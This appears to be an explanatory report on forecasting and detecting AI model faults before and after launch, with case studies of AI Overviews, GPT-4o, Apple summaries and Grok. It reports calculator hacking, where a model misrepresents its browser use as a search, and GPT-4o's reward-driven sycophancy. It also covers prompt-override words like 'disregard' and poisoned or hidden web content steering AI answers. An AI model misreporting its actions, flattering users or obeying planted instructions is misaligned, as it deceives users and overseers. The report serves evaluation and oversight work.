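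The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. It compared replaying conversations with the older approach, a collection of deliberately difficult prompts. In 13 cases, both methods could make a prediction and the real rate of misbehavior changed by at least half. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

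Forecasting the rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. However, for GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts the team fixed before seeing the results, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. After the launch, the team improved its simulation and revised even those forecasts.

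Some of the forecasts were far too low. In what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents the action as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Answers that encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot are more worrying. Their forecast rate was 10.6 per 100,000, close to the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. On a service that gives a billion answers a day, that error would mean about 215,000 more of these answers daily than forecast.

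The researchers traced the largest errors mainly to differences between their simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. They estimated that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5 times, which suggests that engineering can fix much of the problem. OpenAI seems to have made progress since. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 times for a simulation of a model it had already released. The card also includes forecasts made before the new model's release, such as 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much, and a company that keeps improving its method may never find out how accurate its forecasts were.

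The method can also find faults that nobody had defined. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that launch. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, examined in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

OpenAI says the replay method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion answers a day, a fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

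The sample used by Williams and colleagues also excludes business customers, outside programs that use the API, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The simulation covers one reply at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

Past conversations are a better guide to a model swap than to a new feature. When Google puts a new model behind AI Mode, people will probably ask much the same things as before. But their questions changed when Google first put AI answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. Google reported that people with AI Overviews were asking longer and more complex questions. Replaying old searches would have tested the feature on questions people had written for search without AI answers.

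Replaying works less well for agents, which carry out tasks with tools, because the simulation must also imitate the files, websites and programs that the agent uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own employees, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. OpenAI later added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. By the rule of three, even if 54,000 tasks produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 18,000.

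Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five OpenAI models to estimate rates of misbehavior, and 95% of the estimates were within roughly a factor of eleven of the rates in real use. An outside auditor could therefore learn something about a new chatbot before its launch, if the company gave access to the model. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents, and people barely used agents when WildChat was collected.

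### How much harm a gradual launch prevents

Live traffic offers far more trials than a test. If a service gives a billion answers a day, running the new model on 1% of traffic for one day produces 10 million answers. The fault that occurs once in 7 million answers has a 76% chance of appearing at least once among them, compared with 1.4% in the test of 100,000 prompts. To catch the fault, someone must still notice a bad answer among the 10 million.

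A simple model shows what staging saves. Let *V* be the number of answers per day, *p* the share that fail, and *f* the share of traffic on the new model. Let *n* be the number of failures needed before anyone recognizes a pattern, and *L* the response lag in days. Failures then occur at a rate of *fVp* a day, so

time to detection = *n* / (*fVp*) days,

total failures = *n* + *fVpL*.

Suppose *V* is 1 billion, *p* is 1 in 100,000, *n* is 1,000 and *L* is one day. A full launch produces 10,000 failures a day. The company recognizes the fault after 2.4 hours, and another 10,000 failures occur while it repairs the fault, for a total of 11,000. A launch to 1% of traffic produces 100 failures a day. The company then takes 10 days to recognize the fault, but only 100 more failures occur during the repair, for a total of 1,100.

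The first 1,000 failures happen either way. Staging delays them, but it prevents only the later failures that occur while the company is responding. If the company could repair the fault instantly, both launches would end with 1,000 failures, and the full launch would get there ten days sooner. With a one-hour repair, the full launch would end with about 1,400 failures and the staged launch with about 1,000. For faults of this kind, the defenders of fast launches have a good point, provided that companies can repair a model within an hour or so.

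The calculation also assumes that the trial lasts long enough. A trial of *W* days reaches *n* failures only if the fault is at least as common as

*p* = *n* / (*fVW*).

For a two-day trial at 1% of traffic, that is one in 20,000. The fault in the example is five times rarer, so it causes only 200 failures in two days. The company sees nothing wrong and gives the model to everyone. The remaining 800 failures take about two hours and the repair takes a day, so the total is 11,000 again and the short trial has prevented no harm.

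A ramp is a better compromise. If the company starts at 1% and moves to 10% after a day, the fault will have caused 1,000 failures after 1.9 days. If the company then stays at 10% during the repair, the total is 2,000. This avoids most of the harm of a full launch without keeping nearly everyone on the old model for ten days, which matters if the new model is better on average.

The model leaves out another advantage of a gradual launch, which is that the people still on the old AI model serve as a comparison group. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product and people's questions changed. Comparing this week's new model with last week's old one can therefore mislead. Running both at the same time and randomly assigning users to one or the other avoids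 most of this problem.

The comparison needs surprisingly little traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

graded answers. For the rise in emotional reliance from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, that is about 92,000 answers per group, or roughly 13 minutes of a 1% trial on the billion-answer service. So a short trial can catch a fault quickly if the company is already measuring it. If not, the trial can even be reassuring, as when a small comparison of a 2025 GPT-4o update looked good because, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it lacked the right signals to reveal the model's flattery.

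### Faults that break the model

If failures become recognizable after a fixed number of cases, a staged launch reduces harm only during the response lag. But some harms take a fixed time to appear, however many people they affect. A user who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, or follows bad advice about a diet, may show no sign of harm for weeks. If detection takes 30 days and repair takes one more, a full launch produces 310,000 failures and a 1% launch produces 3,100. Instant repair would prevent only the last day's failures, because the rest occur before anyone detects the problem.

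The same happens when a company relies on auditing a fixed-size sample. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 real replies from a two-week period. They assumed they would notice any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. A fault would have to produce about 20 cases on average, or 2.86 per 100,000 replies, for them to be nearly certain of seeing ten. On the billion-answer service, a fault just below that rate could occur 28,000 times a day.

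That sample amounts to 50,000 replies a day. The example fault, which occurs once in 100,000 replies, would take 20 days to appear ten times in the sample, whether the model served everyone or only 1% of traffic. Over those 20 days, the full launch would cause 210,000 failures and the 1% launch 2,100. A larger audience speeds up detection only if users report the failures or the company examines more answers as the audience grows.

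The table compares these cases for the same fault, assuming that the trial continues until someone recognizes it. In the last row, the fault appears only when attackers exploit it.

| How the company recognizes the fault | Repair time | Failures, full launch | Failures, 1% launch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 failures | Instant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 1,000 failures | One hour | about 1,400 | about 1,000 |
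| After 1,000 failures | One day | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| When harm appears after 30 days | One day | 310,000 | 3,100 |
| When an audit of 50,000 answers a day finds ten cases | One day | 210,000 | 2,100 |
| After 1,000 failures, but attackers wait for the full launch | One day | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Attackers have good reasons to wait for the full launch. Someone who plants hidden instructions in a web page gains more when everyone's assistant reads it, and using the trick during a trial risks exposing it. Pranksters also arrive late, because they hear about a feature when it becomes famous. Google tested AI Overviews on a share of live searches before opening it to the whole US, but after the launch the company saw new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. A longer trial would not have helped much against people who had not yet started. Hiring people to attack the model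 before the launch is a better defense, since they have no reason to hold back.

Counting failures also makes little sense when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a fault that could kill someone occurs once in a billion answers. A two-week trial at 1% of traffic has only a 13% chance of producing a case, and if it does, the company learns of the fault only after that person has been harmed. A trial can still limit how many people suffer the same harm, but to prevent the first case, a company has to search for the fault deliberately.

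Finally, a trial reveals little about groups that are barely represented in it. If a model gives a billion answers a day, one in 1,000 of them is in a particular language, and a fault spoils one in 1,000 of those, a full launch would cause 1,000 failures a day. A 1% trial that includes the language would produce ten a day, so it would take 100 days to reach 1,000. A trial only in English would produce none, and speakers of the other language would first encounter the fault at the full launch.

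## Who notices failures when users did not choose the model?

People who did not choose a model are in a worse position to notice its failures than the developers and volunteers who often try it first. But a model built into a widely used product reaches so many people that the company may still hear of a fault sooner, though only after many more people have run into it.

In the earlier calculation, *n* was the number of failures needed before anyone recognizes a pattern. That number depends on who is using the model. Suppose a company investigates after *m* reports, and a share *r* of failures lead someone to recognize the problem and report it. Then

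*n* = *m* / *r*.

Developers testing a new model are looking for faults, often compare it with the old one and know where to complain, so *r*, the share of failures they report, should be fairly high. Someone who looked up a train time has little reason to do any of this. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 100,000 and the company acts after 20 reports. If early testers receive a million answers a day and report one failure in ten, the company gets its twentieth report after 20 days and 200 failures. If a default audience receives a billion answers a day and reports one failure in 1,000, the company gets its twentieth report after two days and 20,000 failures. These reporting rates are invented, but they show how a company can learn of a fault ten times sooner after a mass launch, even though a hundred times as many failures have occurred by then.

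### Few people check

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences remained after controlling for the wording of the search and each person's habits, although data of this kind can't establish that the summaries caused them.

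People who see an AI summary in Google's search results open fewer of the pages that might contradict it. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited about 1,000 Americans to install a browser extension. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews for two weeks and moved the other results up. On searches that would have shown a summary, this group averaged 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.38 for people who saw the summaries.

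Readers may check an AI answer without clicking its links, because they already know the answer or see a conflicting headline further down the page. But people probably overestimate how often they check. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked the links. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's 1%, even allowing for the different countries and methods.

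Distrust doesn't solve the problem either. In August 2025, 46% of Americans who had seen AI summaries had little or no trust in them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Yet *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment that showed people AI summaries alongside user reviews, found that the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. People who called a summary unhelpful were often still influenced by it.

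Many users would not notice a model swap. When Agarwal and Sen removed people's summaries, over 95% of those people either noticed no change or were unsure, and none of the unsure ones correctly guessed what had happened. Replacing the model that writes the summaries changes the page far less than removing them.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI summary for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who asks how or why something happens usually doesn't know the answer, so the people who see the most summaries may also be the least able to judge them.

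People who choose an AI product seem somewhat more careful. A later Reuters Institute survey, reported in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), found that 42% of those who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. The survey classed 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. These answers are also self-reported, so the real difference in checking could be smaller or larger.

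### Few people report, and they cannot switch the summaries off

Even people who recognize a bad answer seldom press a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined about 36,000 exchanges with a chat assistant for programmers and found that the programmers rarely used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though they are the kind of early users one would expect to give feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that people who rate answers are a self-selected group and may be more likely to rate notably good or bad ones. Users are unlikely to complain about a plausible answer that gets a year wrong.

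If people could turn an AI feature off, a jump in the number doing so after a model swap would be another signal to the company that something may have gone wrong. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) found that users, parents and schools can block Google entirely but cannot turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode, though people have to click to enter AI Mode.

In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen used an extension to send a third group to AI Mode for every search. Many of these people quit the study, and many others installed different extensions to get around it. Their dissatisfaction showed up in the data within days because they could see the change and had a way out. An off switch might reveal similar dissatisfaction, but it would do little to expose errors that users can't see.

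### What a mass audience can find

A huge audience includes people whom developers would not think to recruit as testers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald, describes several of them. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an AI Overview saying there were no credible reports of his death. He noticed the mistake because a news headline about the death appeared directly underneath. Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, argued that anyone could get Google's summaries to call them a "world expert" by writing a blog post that said so. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tested this by inventing a hot-dog-eating championship and naming himself the winner. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists.

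User reports can also contain information that automated checks miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without user feedback. When the model could not fix a problem without feedback, an AI grader often failed to recognize the properly corrected answer. A company that relies on AI graders could therefore miss some faults that its users would report.

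These are good reasons to listen to a mass audience, but weaker reasons to skip a smaller trial first. A company can hire specialists to test a model before launch. Common Sense Media's testers, using child accounts, searched for extreme weight loss and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. AI Overviews listed skin conditions, while AI Mode recognized a sign of repeated vomiting and urged emergency care. Both features also sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. A teenager in trouble would be unlikely to notice that AI Overviews had missed the warning sign, but specialists could have found both failures in a trial.

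Journalists and pranksters also prefer faults that make a good story. Few people would write to Google because an AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Someone found that error by testing thousands of dull questions.

### The Oumi study

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how accurate AI Overviews were. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 short factual questions, and analyzed 4,326 Google searches in each of two rounds. The first round was in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and the second was in February 2026, shortly after Google switched to Gemini 3.

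| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully supported by the linked sources | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported (calculated from the rows above) | about 54% | about 40% |

The newer version was better for people who read only the answer, but worse for those who wanted to check it. The Times published the comparison in April 2026, more than two months after the swap.

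*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the study was done. Software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the summary and collected the passages it cited. One AI model then judged whether the answer was correct, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of the judgments. In 25 accurate summaries, Oumi found no false positives from its model and about 3% false negatives. This sample is too small to rule out a substantial false-positive rate, since by the rule of three, no errors in 25 independent trials is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

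Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". It also criticized the use of one AI to grade another in a fuller statement to The Deep View, quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google prefers its own smaller, fact-checked version of the test. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by about three percentage points or less.

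The objections weaken the individual percentages more than the comparison between the models. A mistake in the answer key or a consistently harsh grader would count against both models. But the two rounds were four months apart, and web pages and Google's ranking of them also changed in that time, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

The support figure also needs care, because a single unsupported detail makes a summary fail. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the claims in the summaries they studied lacked support from the cited pages. A typical summary made 12 claims, and only 41.9% of the summaries were fully supported. If Gemini 3 wrote longer summaries than Gemini 2, more of them would fail Oumi's test even if each claim were as well supported as before. Oumi put the share of unsupported claims much higher, at a third. It used harder questions and checked claims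 only against the cited passages, whereas Xu and colleagues checked them against the full pages.

### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour?

The Times article said Google was giving "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The estimate multiplies Oumi's error rate by Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. A 9% error rate would mean 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search showed a summary and real searches were as hard as SimpleQA questions, but certainly not every search shows a summary.

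| Share of searches with a summary | Basis | Wrong answers an hour at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumed in the estimate | 51 million |
| 50% | Illustration | 26 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, US Chrome users, January–February 2026 | 22 million |
| 18% | Pew Research Center, US adults, March 2025 | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, US trending searches, March–April 2026 | 7 million |

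The 42% figure is probably the best match, because it comes from people's ordinary searches around the time of Oumi's second round. With that share, the total is above 10 million if the true error rate is above about 4%.

The true figure may be lower. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which pushes the error rate up. On the other hand, Common Sense Media asked its own questions about matters such as current officeholders and sports records, and AI Overviews got 10% to 15% of them wrong. Millions of wrong answers an hour is a safer estimate than tens of millions. Not all of these answers mislead someone. In February 2026, 30% of US adults said they never read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.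 The Decoder also noted that the study did not compare AI Overviews with ordinary search results, which can be wrong too.

### What outside researchers would need

Outsiders can detect a swap like this one without enormous samples, but they don't reliably know what they are testing. About 460 questions in each round would have given them an 80% chance of detecting the change in accuracy, and about 100 correct answers in each round would have given them the same chance of detecting the change in support.

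Labeling each answer with its model version would help most. Without a label, The Decoder could only infer that Google was probably running a Flash version of Gemini 3 during the February test. Google may also send easy and hard questions to different models, which Digital Today noted can make accuracy measurements fluctuate. Google's API customers already pick a model by name, so labeling answers in Search should not be technically difficult.

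Without labels, a changed answer is poor evidence that the model changed. When Common Sense Media repeated questions about history, 43% of the repeats produced materially different answers. Researchers have to ask each question several times to distinguish a model change from this ordinary variation. They would also need a dated log of changes to the model, the rules for choosing sources, and the rules for deciding when a summary appears. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in ranking for a change in the model's behavior.

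Stable access is the hardest to get. Oumi used a modified browser tool to avoid Google's bot detection. Xu and colleagues disguised their crawler as an ordinary Mac browser and retried blocked searches up to 20 times, all from a single location in Virginia. Google flagged and removed many of Common Sense Media's test accounts. Google has good reasons to block bots and abusive accounts. It offers outside evaluators a test environment, but the product may behave differently there than it does for the public. Xu and colleagues want a data-sharing agreement or an API built for audits, and Common Sense Media wants protected accounts on the live product.

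With such access, researchers could run the same questions every week and publish a comparison within days of a swap. They should keep some questions private so that a company cannot tune its model to the test. But with a sample the size of Oumi's, they could reliably detect only changes of about 1.7 percentage points or more in an error rate near 9%. If a fault affects one answer in 100,000, a sample that size has only about a 4% chance of including it. Finding faults that rare still depends on the company's own monitoring and on the few users who complain.

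## What happened when faulty AI features reached mass audiences?

In the best-documented cases, people outside the company usually spotted the fault, and the company took from a few hours to more than a month to deal with it. Of the eight faults described below, only one clearly came from a new model. Most of the others came from the instructions a company gave its model, the material its software fetched for the model to read, or a decision about what the feature should do. Going back to the previous model would probably have fixed only one of the eight.

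### AI Overviews, May 2024

Google began showing AI Overviews to all US users on May 14, 2024, and planned to reach more than a billion people by the end of that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). Google said that besides running a volunteer trial, it had tested the feature on samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic, and had used red teams, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

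Within days, people were sharing absurd answers. Someone who searched for "how many rocks should I eat?" got a suggestion to eat one a day, and a pizza recipe included glue.

The advice about eating rocks came from an existing web page. To produce an AI Overview, Google's ranking systems find relevant pages, and the model writes an answer that those pages support. Little serious material about eating rocks existed online, a situation Google calls a data void. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. The AI Overview repeated the joke and linked to the page. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum, where someone had apparently also been joking.

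This also explains why the tests missed the problem. A sample of typical searches leaves out the strange ones, and a trial on live traffic includes only what people ask during the trial. According to Google, practically no one had asked the rock question before the screenshots spread. A red team might have thought of it, but there are too many silly questions to test them all.

Google learned of the errors largely from social media, where many of the screenshots were fake. It said the supposed summaries about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. These fakes were more alarming than the real answers about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. A company has to work out which complaints are real before it can fix the errors.

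In the week of May 20, Google said it was taking "swift action". On May 30, sixteen days after the launch, it reported more than a dozen technical changes. It had improved its detection of nonsensical searches, limited the use of satire, and restricted forum posts in answers where they could give misleading advice. It also stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search where they had not helped. None of the examples it gave involved returning to an earlier model. Changing models would not have fixed the lack of serious pages about eating rocks, though a better model might have detected the satire.

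These changes did not fully fix the problem. Fortune (2024) reported on June 12 that asking how much glue to put on pizza could still produce the same advice, now citing a press article. That article was probably about the original mistake, which would mean that news coverage had begun to fill the data void.

Fortune also cited figures from BrightEdge, a marketing company, suggesting that Google had gradually cut the share of searches with an AI Overview from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge had used an unrepresentative set of searches. If Google did cut back, the repair was crude but useful, because showing fewer summaries also reduces harm from faults nobody has identified yet.

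### What one in 7 million counts

The one in 7 million figure comes from Google's post of May 30, which said the company had found fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. A violation is a summary with potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, so the figure doesn't count errors that break no policy, such as a wrong date.

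The 9% error rate in Oumi's later test, which The Decoder reported, and the one-in-7-million figure measure different things, so they could both be right. On ordinary accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews did about as well in its tests as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a passage from a web page.

The rate is also per unique query, which means Google counts a query once however many people type it. Suppose 7 million different queries produce summaries, one of the summaries breaks the rules, and each of the other queries comes from a single person. If 100,000 people type the bad query after it goes viral, about 1.4% of the summaries people see will break the rules, but the rate per unique query will still be one in 7 million. Real traffic is much less lopsided, and the rate can also overstate how often people see bad summaries if only one person types the bad query while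 many people type the others.

Google also counted only the violations it had found. It gave the figure while describing how it monitored feedback and outside reports, and did not explain how it looked for violations nobody had reported.

### Health answers, January 2026

In the same post, Google said that it already had strong guardrails for health questions and had tightened them further. About twenty months later, The Guardian investigated AI Overviews on liver tests. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the summaries gave ranges for normal results without important context such as age, sex and ethnicity. A person with a worrying result could therefore have concluded that it was fine.

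Google removed the AI Overviews for two searches, one about the normal range for liver blood tests and the other about liver function tests. Neither search produced an AI Overview when Gizmodo checked two days after The Guardian's report (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026).

But slightly reworded versions of the searches could still produce a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Although Google wrote in 2024 that it did not simply "fix" queries one by one, it seems to have done almost exactly that here, at least as a first step. Blocking a phrase takes little time and is unlikely to break anything else, but people can ask about a blood test in dozens of ways. Google said it doesn't comment on individual removals, so it may have made broader changes without announcing them.

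It is also unclear when these answers first appeared, so nobody outside Google can calculate how long they went unnoticed. A missing qualification in a medical answer is much harder to notice than advice to eat rocks.

Data voids remained a problem. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, September 2026) described how an Oregon man and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. According to the FBI, the man had manipulated AI Overviews to persuade women that he was a professional football player. Someone had apparently planted false material for Google's systems to find, whereas the rock answer came from a joke they found by accident.

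### The word "disregard", May 2026

On May 22, 2026, a user on X pointed out that AI Overviews could no longer handle a search for the word "disregard". The summary treated the word as an instruction and said it would ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) found similar trouble with "remember", "forget" and "finished", and adding the word "definition" did not help. People could still find a dictionary entry by scrolling past a large blank space.

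A Google spokesperson said the bug was unrelated to the new version of Search announced three days earlier, according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, later said on a podcast that Google had been expanding its definitions to a much longer list of words in many more languages, and that the AI system treated some of the new words as instructions, according to PPC Land's summary. Extensions of existing features like this one don't get launch announcements.

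Google acknowledged the fault quickly. Android Authority published its article at 3:08 PM Eastern time and added the company's reply five minutes later. By then Google was working on a fix. Google has not said when it added the new definitions, so it is unknown how long the fault had existed before the post on X.

The fix took longer, though accounts of it differ. Mehta (2026) wrote in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* on June 15 that Google had not yet fixed the bug. He had searched for "you mean a lot to me", a phrase someone might want to look up, and got an affectionate reply. According to Reid, Google had fixed the bug by the time the podcast appeared on June 26. Google may have fixed single words first and phrases later, or finished the work between those dates. Either way, a complete fix could have taken up to five weeks, even though Google controls both the model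 and the servers.

Mehta also typed his phrase into Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three gave cooler replies than the AI Overview did. Since Reid says Search and Gemini run on the same underlying models, the fault probably lay in how Search handled the phrase. This evidence is weak because Mehta could not know which version of Gemini wrote the summary.

Reid argued that the bug did little harm and that Google checks medical and financial searches more carefully before a launch. That priority is sensible, because a broken definition matters much less than bad advice about a disease to the AI Overviews audience, which PPC Land put at more than 2.5 billion people a month. But the liver answers were in a category that gets the extra checks, and they still reached the public.

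### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a useful comparison because OpenAI owned no operating system and had built ChatGPT's audience directly. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They had chosen the app but not the update, which OpenAI did not announce in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to how it had trained the new version. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to prompts, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up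 and thumbs-down ratings.

People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on the thumbs signal, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training begins to push the model toward flattery. Changes that look harmless when engineers test them separately, as OpenAI says these did, can still reverse the result when combined.

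The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, so the result was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

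Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The mistake is easier to see afterwards, since testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates that turn out fine.

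OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation) to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

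Detection therefore took about three days and the response about two. An instant rollback on Sunday would have spared users at most two of the five days, and the new system prompt had already reduced the harm during those two days.

Some concerns about GPT-4o remained after OpenAI rolled back the update. The company said it had been discussing the model's risk of sycophancy for a while, and it described the restored version only as "more balanced". It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let concerns about behavior block a release even when the numbers look good, add an optional early trial for some updates, and announce even small changes.

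### Apple's false headlines, December 2024 to January 2025

Apple's notification summaries failed for a much smaller audience, but the response was far slower. The feature condensed several alerts from an app into a line or two. It was optional and worked only on the latest iPhones, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

In December 2024, one summary of BBC alerts falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, noted on December 14 that a similar summary of New York Times alerts had read "Netanyahu arrested", when the story was about an arrest warrant. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) described one of the later errors, a summary that named Luke Littler the winner of a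 darts final before it was played.

The summaries appeared beside the news organizations' own logos, so readers had little reason to suspect that Apple's software had written them. But the BBC's staff knew what the original headline had said and complained in December, so Apple did not need elaborate monitoring to learn of the fault.

But Apple did not reply until January, when it promised a software update that would make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this inadequate because labeling a headline as possibly wrong doesn't correct it. In mid-January, about a month after the false Mangione alert, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, first in test versions of its next system updates. Ordinary users had to wait for the finished versions.

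Willison understood that a 3-billion-parameter model running on the phone wrote the summaries. A model that small is more likely to make mistakes such as confusing a warrant with an arrest. But Apple also chose to shorten headlines that were already short and to publish the results under another company's name without a human check, so the errors were at least partly due to product decisions.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Testing could not establish that. Human headline writers make mistakes too, as Apple could reasonably have answered, but their employers choose them and take responsibility for what they write. Apple kept the summaries for other kinds of apps and displayed them in italics.

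### Grok's posts, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, which Musk also owns. Users can call on it in public conversations, where everyone can read its replies.

At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated the code that gives Grok its instructions and accidentally restored old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted people's posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. During that time, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler.

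X users found the fault in Grok. *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes a July 8 statement in which xAI said that "millions of users on X" helped it identify problems quickly. This is a fair point in favor of a mass audience, though it helped that Grok's answers were public. One offensive post could reach thousands of people who knew at once that something was wrong. When ChatGPT flatters someone, usually only that person sees it, and OpenAI needed three days to recognize a pattern.

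Because the posts were public, the harm also spread to people who hadn't asked Grok anything. xAI turned off Grok's replies, then began deleting the posts. By July 12, the company had apologized, removed the old code and restructured the system.

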